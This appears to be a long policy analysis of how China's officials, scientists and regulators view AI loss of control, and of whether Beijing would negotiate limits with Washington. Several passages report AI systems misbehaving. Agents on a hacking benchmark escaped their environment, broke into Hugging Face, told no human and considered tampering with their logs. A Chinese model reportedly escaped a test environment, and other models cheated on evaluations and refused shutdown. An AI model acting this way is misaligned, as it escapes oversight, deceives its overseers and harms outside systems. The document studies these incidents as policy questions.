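Chen was not arguing against rapid development. He began by calling AI "the main arena of global technological competition", then set out Xi's guidance that China should treat AI as a strategic industry and mobilise the whole nation's resources behind it, with innovation as the driving force and security as the minimum requirement.

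He then listed six risks, which the financial website JRJ reproduced in Chinese:

1. "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to mass-produce political rumours and stir up antagonism. This directly threatens political security.
2. AI is making cyberattacks cheaper and more automatic. Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as landmarks, and said some countries and organisations could now find software flaws in bulk and chain them into attacks.
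3. Foreign spies use AI to collect data, while careless Chinese users type secrets into foreign products.
4. Certain countries use trade blacklists, technical standards and closed models to keep others from advancing.
5. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions make it hard to say who is responsible, and the law lags behind.
6. AI is transforming warfare, as the American and Israeli war with Iran showed.

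Most of these risks involve people using AI against China. The passage on opaque algorithms and automated decisions comes closest to loss of control, but Chen's concerns there are social bias, the misuse of personal data and legal responsibility. He also mentioned open-source agents, nicknamed "lobsters", whose access to a user's device could fall into the wrong hands, but there too the danger is a person taking over the AI. The word shikong (loss of control) does not appear in the six risks as JRJ printed them.

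Chen's remedies also fit a fear of opponents better than a fear of escaped AI. He put the Party's overall leadership first, including its control of the internet and data, according to the Taiwanese news site udn's *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」*. He also wanted a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, which might help against a misbehaving AI. But he asked for more research on chips and core software and faster construction of computing infrastructure, the opposite of what a stop would require, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*. Abroad, he wanted fair and open international rules and said China would "firmly oppose hegemonism and technological barriers", as translated in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

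Western news outlets disagreed about what Chen meant. The Los Angeles Times read his article as a warning about "runaway AI capabilities". Bloomberg, in The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, said he saw the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry. Kuo contrasted Chen's article with the American debate, which has concentrated on AI escaping human control or threatening humanity.

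Bloomberg and Kuo described the list of risks more accurately. "Runaway capabilities" could just mean abilities growing very fast, which Chen did describe, but many readers will take it to mean AI that nobody controls. The American official who said the article matched private thinking in Beijing may therefore have confirmed only a worry about hostile propaganda and foreign hackers.

As an example of the hostile propaganda Chen fears, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Kuo that a deepfake of Xi making an announcement he never made could spread quickly and cause chaos. Recent events also supported some of Chen's other worries. The week before, researchers in California had revealed a hacking tool that could take over millions of accounts on WeChat, China's most popular messaging app. Anthropic had also said that Moonshot AI was passing its users' queries to Claude, including sensitive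 data from video surveillance linked to the Chinese military.

The article is therefore good evidence that the head of the security service fears American dominance and opponents who use AI, but weak evidence that he fears AI escaping everyone's control. His job is to worry about hostile people, though, and other parts of the state use different language. Three days before his article, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* ran a headline saying that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks. In July, a Xinhua commentary on Xi's Shanghai speech described China as working to prevent AI from getting out of control and harming human welfare.

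Chen's passage on cyberattacks may matter most for an agreement. An AI that can break into networks on a large scale would endanger the Party whether an American agency controlled it or it acted on its own. Limits on that ability could therefore appeal even to someone who had never thought about escaped AI. Chan, though, concluded from the article that China needs to move faster and use AI to repair its own weaknesses.

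### Chinese reactions to the Hugging Face break-in

The July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models, gave Chinese officials a real case, in the United States, of AI escaping its operators' control. OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to work on ExploitGym, a large set of tasks testing how well AI can exploit real software flaws, according to ChinaTalk. Some of the tasks seemed impossible, and the highly persistent agents looked for a way out. The Los Angeles Times reported that 700 agents went rogue.

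None of the agents alerted a human. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. METR found that at least a fifth of the agents had been interested in tampering with records of their actions. Both reports also came out in Chinese, so officials in Beijing could read the details.

Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), published a week after Xi's Shanghai speech, treated the break-in as the most important news of that week. It is unclear whether Xi knew about the break-in when he warned of loss of control on 17 July.

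Some Chinese coverage took the danger seriously. Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of the Ministry of Science and Technology, emphasized that no human had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. It concluded that AI safety researchers could no longer avoid the question of how to stop agents from amplifying risks by working together. ChinaTalk found it remarkable that a state-directed paper gave such prominence to an event that had little to do with China. But the article mentioned no policy measures, so ChinaTalk inferred that the issue might not yet be a top priority for decision-makers.

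State-led channels on Weibo, a Chinese social network, gave the story a patriotic slant, promoting hashtags that said OpenAI had lost control of its model and Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese one for help. Hugging Face did use a Chinese model, running Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers, because commercial frontier models were useless for studying the attack, whose details set off their safety filters. Xinhua wrote that the Chinese model had "saved the day". A Hugging Face executive credited it with helping to contain the attack quickly, but ChinaTalk concluded that the company had mostly used it to investigate afterwards. ChinaTalk also cautioned that Beijing may not have ordered this coverage, since Chinese media know that nationalist stories attract an audience.

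Chinese security experts mostly proposed better defences. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under the industry ministry, said that defenders must use AI to fight AI, monitor at machine speed and treat every agent as a possible traitor. Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the cybersecurity company Qihoo 360, said that a human hacker gives up after several hundred failures, but an agent can fail ten thousand times and then succeed. He wanted firm limits on each agent's running time, computing power, permissions and network access, and an automatic cut-off when it behaved abnormally. He also wanted companies in sensitive fields to have models they could run and control themselves.

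These experts worried about AI that acts without instructions, so the fear of escaped AI does exist in China. But a country can adopt their remedies and keep developing more capable models, and "use AI to fight AI" is a reason to do so.

Another obstacle is that the two governments could both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about what counts as an example of it. On 30 August, the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian published a long attack on Anthropic, accusing it of serving Washington's arms race and of mistaking its own safety standards for the world's. The account demanded a scientific definition of safety that both countries could accept and that distinguished real threats from mere competition. ChinaTalk took this to mean that Beijing would not take its idea of AI safety from Americans.

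### Whether fear would lead to negotiation

Daniel Remler argues against expecting a deal because Beijing may treat uncontrollable AI as a problem for its own police and regulators, and may not want to negotiate while it believes it is behind. When Washington and Beijing failed to hold the preparatory talks they had planned before their September summit, Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic & International Studies said that having few or no guardrails on AI "likely suits both Trump and Xi just fine".

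Chinese police and regulators have no authority over American laboratories, so if China's leaders come to believe that an American AI could escape and harm China, they will have a reason to seek limits on what Americans build. Being behind in the AI race can also make a deal attractive to China. Chan told the Los Angeles Times that China appeared increasingly willing to discuss an agreement as it seemed to fall further behind, and that it was watching incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in very closely.

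These replies show that Beijing could reasonably go from fear to negotiation, but not that it has done so. Chen's article and the reactions to the break-in mostly support Remler on that question, since the remedies in them are largely domestic. Chan himself has argued that China will have to see AI safety as a priority at home before it takes meaningful action, as happened with climate policy. ChinaTalk's impression at the end of the summer was that Beijing knew cyber threats would reach China eventually but did not yet feel much urgency.

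Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, objects on different grounds. He told Kuo that Beijing's view of AI safety going into the talks was shaped by rivalry rather than a shared humanitarian mission. He read Chen's article as setting a red line that China would never trade away data sovereignty or political security for an international safety agreement.

The regime-survival argument, however, is based on the assumption that each government is selfish, so it does not depend on a shared mission. It is also not clear that a stop would require the trade that Gao describes. An agreement to limit the training of frontier models could leave China's censorship alone, and if uncontrolled AI threatens the Party, signing would protect political security. A minister writing less than two weeks before a summit may also have wanted to strengthen China's bargaining position.

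Gao's point about data is harder to answer. To verify a stop, Americans would need some way to check what Chinese data centres were doing, and those centres may hold information that Chen's ministry exists to keep from foreigners. The Party could want the Americans to stop, and be willing to stop too, but still refuse to let them inspect the centres.

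## What Chinese scientists and advisers recommend

Several of China's most honoured scientists see uncontrollable AI as a matter for negotiation, though Daniel Remler doubts that Beijing does. In July 2025 some of them met foreign colleagues in Shanghai and called for global red lines for AI, with an international body to coordinate verification. But in December 2026 other senior advisers told a forum in Hong Kong that China should not slow its AI industry without good reason.

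### Who advises the leadership

Academics are among the main ways policy ideas reach the Chinese government, and many advise senior leaders, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The academics are not fully independent, because university presidents are generally Party officials and research priorities stay in line with national aims.

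The advisers best known abroad have all warned of catastrophic risks from AI. Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He heads the AI college at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Xi has publicly praised his work. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sits on a national committee on AI governance. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, runs a Tsinghua centre that has long held talks on AI with American think tanks.

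Leaders also hear from people outside this circle. Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and belongs to a national strategic advisory committee on AI. Gong Ke is executive director of an institute that studies China's AI development strategy. Zheng Nanning, who lectured to the Politburo in April 2025, is a former university president and was a delegate to three Party congresses. AI Safety in China noted that he had rarely discussed large AI models in public. None of the three signed the joint statements that Yao and his colleagues issued with foreign scientists between 2023 and 2025.

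### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, during an international AI summit in Paris, Xue's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's institute in Shanghai hosted the launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association. Fu Ying presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up.

The British institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, had an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 full-time staff. When Singer and colleagues studied the Chinese association in June 2025, it did not test models and appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website seemed to exist only in English. The association mainly represented China in discussions abroad, and it also advised the government. Fu wrote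 that the association had government support, but it was unclear from which department.

The association is a network of existing organisations. Some of its members test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy under the industry ministry. They check whether models produce output that might harm China's image or help someone make dangerous chemicals, though the quality of the tests is sometimes hard to judge. If an agreement with Washington required a Chinese body to examine models, these members would be better placed to do so than the association itself.

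A paper handed out at the launch proposed "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, and said the world should be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. A stop would require something close to that, but the paper set no threshold. The paper is hard to reconcile with an article Fu wrote for a newspaper that week, in which she defended open-source models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released, arguing that openness makes problems easier to detect.

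Singer and colleagues believe that the experts' concern is genuine, but that the government probably backed the association mostly to take part in global discussions. "Safety" comes before "development" in the association's English name but after it in the Chinese one.

### What the worried scientists have said and signed

Yao told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that people had found a way to create a "new species" many times more powerful than themselves. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. MIRI quotes him as warning in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and calling for attention to existential risks.

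Zeng told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and he signed an open letter that year calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Zeng, Guan and colleagues have argued for red lines that constrain advanced AI and the people who build it. Zeng said on a panel with US senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. Xue said on the same panel that existing regional and bilateral agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be.

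One remedy Zeng proposes in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) is for a superintelligent AI to develop its own empathy and moral intuition, because he expects the current method of training models on human feedback to fail with superintelligence. Party leaders, who tolerate no independent centre of power, would probably not welcome a machine that acted on its own conscience.

Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai, argued in a *People's Daily* journal in February 2025 that existential risks from AI belong on the national security agenda. According to AI Safety in China, he later told an audience at Alibaba that Beijing and Washington could still cooperate on these risks.

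The scientists' most specific proposals come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Each of its five meetings so far has produced a joint statement. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua, convened the first with Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

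| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action to prevent uncontrolled frontier development |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that replicates or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its developers, or enables cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between countries, safety assurances and research on verification |
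| Shanghai, July 2025 | Verifiable global red lines and mandatory safety evaluations |
| London, April 2026 | Joint efforts to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

IDAIS's Beijing statement, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, bears most directly on recursive self-improvement. Under it, no AI should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance." The rule also covers an AI that creates new systems of equal or greater ability. It would forbid an AI from building its successor alone, but would allow a company to approve each step and let the AI do most of the work.

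Zhang Peng, head of the company now called Z.ai, signed the Beijing statement, as did ByteDance's head of research. The next day the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organiser, IDAIS. IDAIS does not name the officials or mention any promise.

The London meeting focused more on dangers that governments already accept. Its signatories, including Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, warned that within a year people with little technical skill would be able to launch some cyberattacks that only states can manage now. They mentioned loss of control as one of a broader set of challenges ahead, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, later named similar cyber threats in his article. Governments could act on much of the London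 statement by protecting infrastructure and strengthening safeguards on models, without stopping research.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin went further in October 2025 by signing the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. More than 71,000 people have signed.

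The Future of Life Institute, the American nonprofit that organised the statement, named Yao among the prominent signatories. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* named both men. The institute also listed an AI company executive called Peng Zhang, without naming the company. This may be Z.ai's Zhang Peng, but the name is common. Zeng told a *People's Daily* commentator in an interview about the statement that it was better to "slow down a bit" than to risk an irreversible situation. China Daily published the interview without calling him a signatory.

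The statement doesn't specify how close to superintelligence a developer may go or who would check, so it is not a plan for a verified stop. Russell, who also signed, described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures and not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", as quoted by Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. But the statement shows that eminent Chinese scientists can publicly demand a prohibition without losing their positions. Eight months later, Tsinghua was still describing Yao as a dean and publicising his work with IDAIS.

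### The Hong Kong forum of December 2026

Tsinghua and two other universities held a forum on AI governance in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, two days after Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published essays on slowing development. Xinhua quoted speakers on legal frameworks and the role of universities, and did not mention any dispute about slowing down. The fullest account in English comes from the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper that drew on reporting by the South China Morning Post.

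Gao Wen told the forum that "development is paramount." He said regulators should not curb progress over any single worry and should concentrate on making AI trustworthy. Gong Ke called AI a human-built engineering system, not an uncontrollable natural force. He said evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful figures with vested interests. His model was civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and he wanted companies to be required to report incidents.

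Gong's suspicion of company heads is reasonable, since a slowdown could protect companies already in the lead. But market forces reward whoever releases a model first, so they are a poor guide to how fast it is safe to go. The comparison with aviation also supports slowing down, because regulators don't let an airline carry passengers in a new aircraft until its maker has shown that it is safe, and nobody can yet show that for superintelligence.

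Xue Lan, who moderated the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. He said recursive self-improvement had already begun, but thought stronger mechanisms for checking models might be a better answer than slowing down, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Xue had signed the Beijing red lines, so a Chinese expert can support banning certain kinds of AI and still doubt the case for slowing development.

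The panellists did see room for cooperation with Washington. Gong wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report to each other. Gao supported cooperation on the grounds that it would speed up AI progress.

### Gao Wen's exception

Gao said "development is paramount", but he also said, according to the Free Press Journal, that any restrictions should fall on AI that could exceed what its designers built it to do or change its own goals. The Spanish technology site Xataka summarized the Chinese position as supporting controls but opposing a pause. It said the disagreement was over whether to put the brakes on the whole industry or only on dangerous systems.

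Gao's exception would limit recursive self-improvement only in part. Suppose a company builds an AI to do research, and the AI helps to train a stronger successor. The first AI has stayed within its design and kept its goals, so Gao's restriction might not apply to it, even if nobody can control the successor. Much of today's AI-assisted research works this way. The restriction applies more clearly in the extreme case where an AI designs its successors without human help and their abilities or aims drift from what anyone intended. The Beijing red line is stricter than Gao's restriction because it covers the creation of new systems as well as changes an AI makes to itself.

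The scope of Gao's proposal depends on the word "could". If developers can't tell beforehand when a model will cross its limits, as Xue warned, a rule that applies only afterwards comes too late. But a rule for every model that might cross them could apply to most frontier systems, which Gao presumably did not want. The published accounts paraphrase him here, so his exact words may have been narrower.

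Still, the restrictions Gao accepted are closer in form to a stop than to pacing. He rejected a general slowdown but agreed that some kinds of AI should face restrictions. American negotiators could ask Beijing to define those kinds, though Gao was discussing what regulators should do, not the terms of a treaty.

### How far advisers' views predict policy

China's leaders have adopted some of the experts' language. In 2021 an advisory body that Xue chaired published ethical norms asking developers to keep AI always under human control. The government's Global AI Governance Initiative used almost the same words two years later, and Xi repeated them in July 2026. Singer and colleagues thought Xi's April 2025 remarks to the Politburo suggested that the association's experts might be influencing the leadership.

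But shared vocabulary doesn't prove who influenced whom. In 2019 Fu Ying led work on principles that included making AI safe and controllable, but the Politburo had already used such language in 2018. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang sounded much like the scientists when he warned of "losing control of technology and ethical lapses", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*, but Xi had named the same two dangers in the same order that January.

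The scientists who favour a prohibition or a slowdown have had less success on policy. Singer and colleagues described the association's experts as a minority in a policy world focused on development and competitiveness. In July 2026 Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down, according to Hajdari's *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026). The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* reports that advisers who expect AI to rescue the economy have helped to drive official enthusiasm for it, and that many of their Chinese critics worry about hype, wasted money and jobs as well as safety.

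Gao's and Gong's views are probably the better guide to current policy because they match Xi's July speech, in which he wanted AI to advance quickly and safeguards to keep up. That match also makes them weak evidence of what either man would advise if the leadership were undecided. Yao's support for a prohibition goes well beyond anything Xi has said in public, so it is good evidence of Yao's own beliefs but not of what Beijing would sign.

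An accident could change which advisers the leaders listen to. Singer and colleagues expected a major incident to turn attention quickly from promoting innovation to managing risk. They also suggested that Chinese leaders would worry more about a danger that arose inside China than about foreign products that most Chinese people can't use. The Hugging Face break-in was an American accident, and most of the Chinese experts who responded to it asked for better defences. After a serious accident in a Chinese laboratory, officials looking for stronger measures would already have a list of red lines signed by Yao, Xue and Zeng.

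## How China regulates and promotes AI at home

If Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI, their rules for AI companies should reflect that fear. Beijing can make these companies wait. In 2023, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, finished its rules on generative AI, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. They released several major products after the rules took effect that August. But those rules mostly concern chatbots' output, and no similar delay over a model's dangerous abilities has become public since.

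### Registration and security assessment

The 2023 rules cover AI services offered to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion, as any general chatbot could, the company behind it must register its algorithm with the regulator and carry out a security assessment. These requirements apply to all the leading Chinese developers.

TC260, a standards committee that works under the regulator, published detailed requirements for the assessment in 2024. A company had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the answers sampled had to be acceptable. The first group of risks covered violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. The others included discrimination, breaches of privacy and inaccurate answers. TC260 also told companies to be cautious with AI that might deceive people, copy itself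 or modify itself, but it did not include these abilities among the 31 risks.

The rules also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, and under the 2023 rules a Chinese company could run the same test without registering anything.

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe control over politically sensitive content as the main force behind China's binding AI rules, ahead of concerns about privacy, discrimination and jobs. They don't expect these priorities to change, though they see officials starting to consider larger dangers.

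### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework contains the fullest official Chinese account of how AI might escape control. The committee has revised it every September since 2024. In the first version, the committee's experts wrote that they could not rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control.

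The second version, from September 2025, added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and introduced the principle of "preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website linked this principle to threats to human survival, The Standard reported. Another commentator on the site, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance, according to China Daily.

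The remedies in the second version include "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. TC260 also wanted humans to keep the final decision at critical stages and developers to leave sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of their training data. Sheehan and Singer call the document the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, but find its remedy for those risks unsatisfying because it consists only of better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others.

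None of this binds developers, but Chinese regulators tend to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than American regulators do. Within four months of the first version, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those on labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025. Labelling is easier to require than most things, though, and a standard that made a company stop training a model would meet much more resistance.

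Sheehan and Singer think the framework is aimed mainly at Chinese officials and companies. The regulator released the second version at a domestic cybersecurity event, although a UN meeting the following week would have given it a foreign audience. This makes it better evidence of real concern than a diplomatic speech would be. But Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework did not lay the groundwork for any particular international agreement.

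TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. In the preface, the committee states that AI has already begun to show recursive self-improvement, and it calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can foresee and control. Amodei had expressed much the same worry two days earlier. However, the committee makes AI innovation and development the top priority in the paragraph introducing its principles. The framework also includes guidance on model research and development, which the 2023 rules do not cover.

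The South Korean news site OhmyNews reported that the third version discusses models that cheated on evaluations and refused orders to shut down. The document sorts risks into five grades and lists catastrophic dangers alongside "cognitive warfare" and threats to China's ideology. It also classifies foreign export controls that cut off supplies as an "inherent" risk of AI. When Xi spoke of inherent risks in July, he seemed to mean flaws in the models themselves, but if he was using the word as TC260 does, he may also have meant American chip restrictions.

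In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, confirmed that the third version of the safety framework is not mandatory but said regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products.

### Agents, emergency plans and a general AI law

Chinese law is most likely to introduce binding requirements on loss of control through rules on AI agents. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. It obliges developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, but doesn't specify how good that ability must be.

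Officials have begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which could settle that. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the world's first. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems, which is almost exactly what OpenAI's agents had done. Even so, such a standard would govern how developers contain an agent and might not limit how capable they could make it.

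Other testing plans are less ambitious. In July 2026 the state began building a safety benchmark for large models, which *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) attributes to concerns about data leaks and hallucinations (false statements by a model).

The Party and the State Council also included AI security in the national emergency plan they revised in February 2025. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) shows how an existing disaster plan might apply to AI. It treats damage of at least billions of dollars as catastrophic, which it notes is consistent with the top tier of China's relief plan for natural disasters. But emergency plans give duties to officials, mostly for after something has gone wrong, and don't restrict what developers may train.

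A general AI law could do that. In May 2025 the law had not moved up the State Council's list of priorities, according to Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025). A year later the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan*. Zhang (2026), in *What do China’s plans for ‘comprehensive’ new AI law mean*, called this the first confirmation that China was drafting such a law.

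The State Council's plan mentions data, computing power, algorithms, intellectual property and supply chain security. A law on those subjects could control frontier training or subsidise it, and the phrase "healthy development" is consistent with both. According to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of news coverage, officials said in November that they were also preparing safety standards to cover AI from development to deployment, but reports gave no timetable. Neither the law nor the standards are currently binding.

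### Kimi K3 and the export of open-weight models

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech at a conference in Shanghai. K3 is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Xi urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source." DigiChina described the release as "seemingly coordinated" with the conference. If it was, officials knew about the release in advance and were willing to showcase it.

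In August researchers said that Kimi K3, a model designed for anyone to download, had bypassed a closed test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. Its developer, Moonshot, did not respond when Reuters asked about it. The behaviour that Wang Lihong warned about a few weeks later had also been reported in a Chinese model.

Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. The government already has the power to limit open releases. Commenting on the report, Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* took the absence of limits as a sign that officials were not worried enough about the security risks to block such releases. That is a reasonable inference, though officials may also see the risks and accept them because popular open models win China influence abroad.

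A formal proposal followed on 16 October. Under the draft, companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code and other core technology of any model that meets one of three conditions. They are set out in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026):

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, use or safety.

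Of the Chinese models released by then, ChinaTalk counted none that had reached the first threshold and four, including Kimi K3, that had passed the second. The draft would also ban exports of some technology, including AI that is highly successful at writing malicious code, escaping test environments or copying itself, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the controls would help "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

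The exemptions are large. The controls would not apply to technology that is already public, and companies exporting open-source technology could qualify for automatic licences, as the law firm Akin explains in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app or over the internet. Colville thought the key question was whether the system would amount to more than extra paperwork. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, concluded that Beijing was making clear it could shut off the supply but was not doing so.

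On 3 December, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal. Only the duty to register exports in advance is in force. ChinaTalk pointed out that the draft could even speed up releases, because it gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules are final.

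Even if finalized, these controls would only limit who outside China can get a model. A company could still train a model far above all three thresholds and sell it to Chinese customers. But in the draft, Chinese officials define the frontier by training compute, so American negotiators would not have to persuade Beijing that such a threshold makes sense. ChinaTalk notes that the draft's figure of 10²⁶ FLOP matches those in a 2023 order by President Biden and California's AI safety law.

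### AI Plus, state money and domestic chips

The government's main AI programme, AI Plus, aims to get AI into use. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, issued in August 2025, encourages adoption in virtually every industry and part of society up to 2035. Cowhig summarizes its six areas as science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation.

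China's draft five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 made the programme a top national priority. The draft mentions AI 52 times, up from 11 in the previous plan. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes the target as integrating AI into 90 percent of the economy by 2030. The State Council's own target is a little narrower, covering the spread of smart devices, agents and similar applications.

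Besides adoption, the draft plan calls for faster breakthroughs in fundamental AI technology and high-performance chips, and the State Council wants more data, computing power and trained people. The state has backed these goals with a chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), set up in May 2024, and an AI fund of 60 billion yuan, set up in January 2025. American export controls make domestic chips more urgent, but China would need many more chips for AI Plus even without them.

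AI Plus's science programme encourages automated research and engineering, which is close to what worries people about frontier AI systems that could improve themselves. An AI that designs batteries does not do this, but a company that learns to automate research in one field will probably try to automate AI research too.

### What Chinese developers want and what they publish

The heads of some Chinese companies openly state goals beyond useful applications. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches humans across most mental tasks. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said at the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that general intelligence was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence that could improve itself.

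Wu may have been talking partly to investors and customers, as American executives do, but there is some engineering behind the ambition. In September 2026, Alibaba said it planned models with five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times.

Chinese companies publish very little about how they test the safety of their models. The American research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, and only nine had results available by the day of launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

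China Economic Review notes that the companies may have tested more models privately. Many of the 857 releases were probably small or older models that nobody would expect to be dangerous, so a count of flagship models would be more informative. Still, the companies published only nine sets of results by launch day in more than five years, which is a poor record when anyone can download their models, and Chinese regulators evidently don't insist on publication.

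The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models for strategic deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, among other dangers. AI Safety in China reported that a state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. China therefore has researchers who can test for dangerous abilities, but no known rule requires a frontier model to pass their tests before release.

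### Whether China is racing

Wu's stated goal, Alibaba's plans, the state's spending on chips and Chen Yixin's description of AI as the main arena of technological competition all fit the view that China is racing to superintelligence. The scale of Chinese training does not. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese runs used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far less than the largest American ones. But a shortage of chips explains at least part of the difference, so the size of these runs is not good evidence that China's ambitions are modest.

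Another view is that Chinese companies are following the Americans as closely as they can. ChinaTalk calls them "fast followers". Distillation is part of the evidence for this view, because copying a stronger model's answers is much cheaper than working out how to produce them. The Associated Press reported that China has answered American accusations of large-scale distillation by accusing Washington of trying to build a "monopoly of the AI industry".

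The American accusations do not show how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's best public model on a coding leaderboard, which would be hard to do by copying answers alone. But it was well behind in offensive hacking. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it had nobody to follow, which suggests that following helps a lot.

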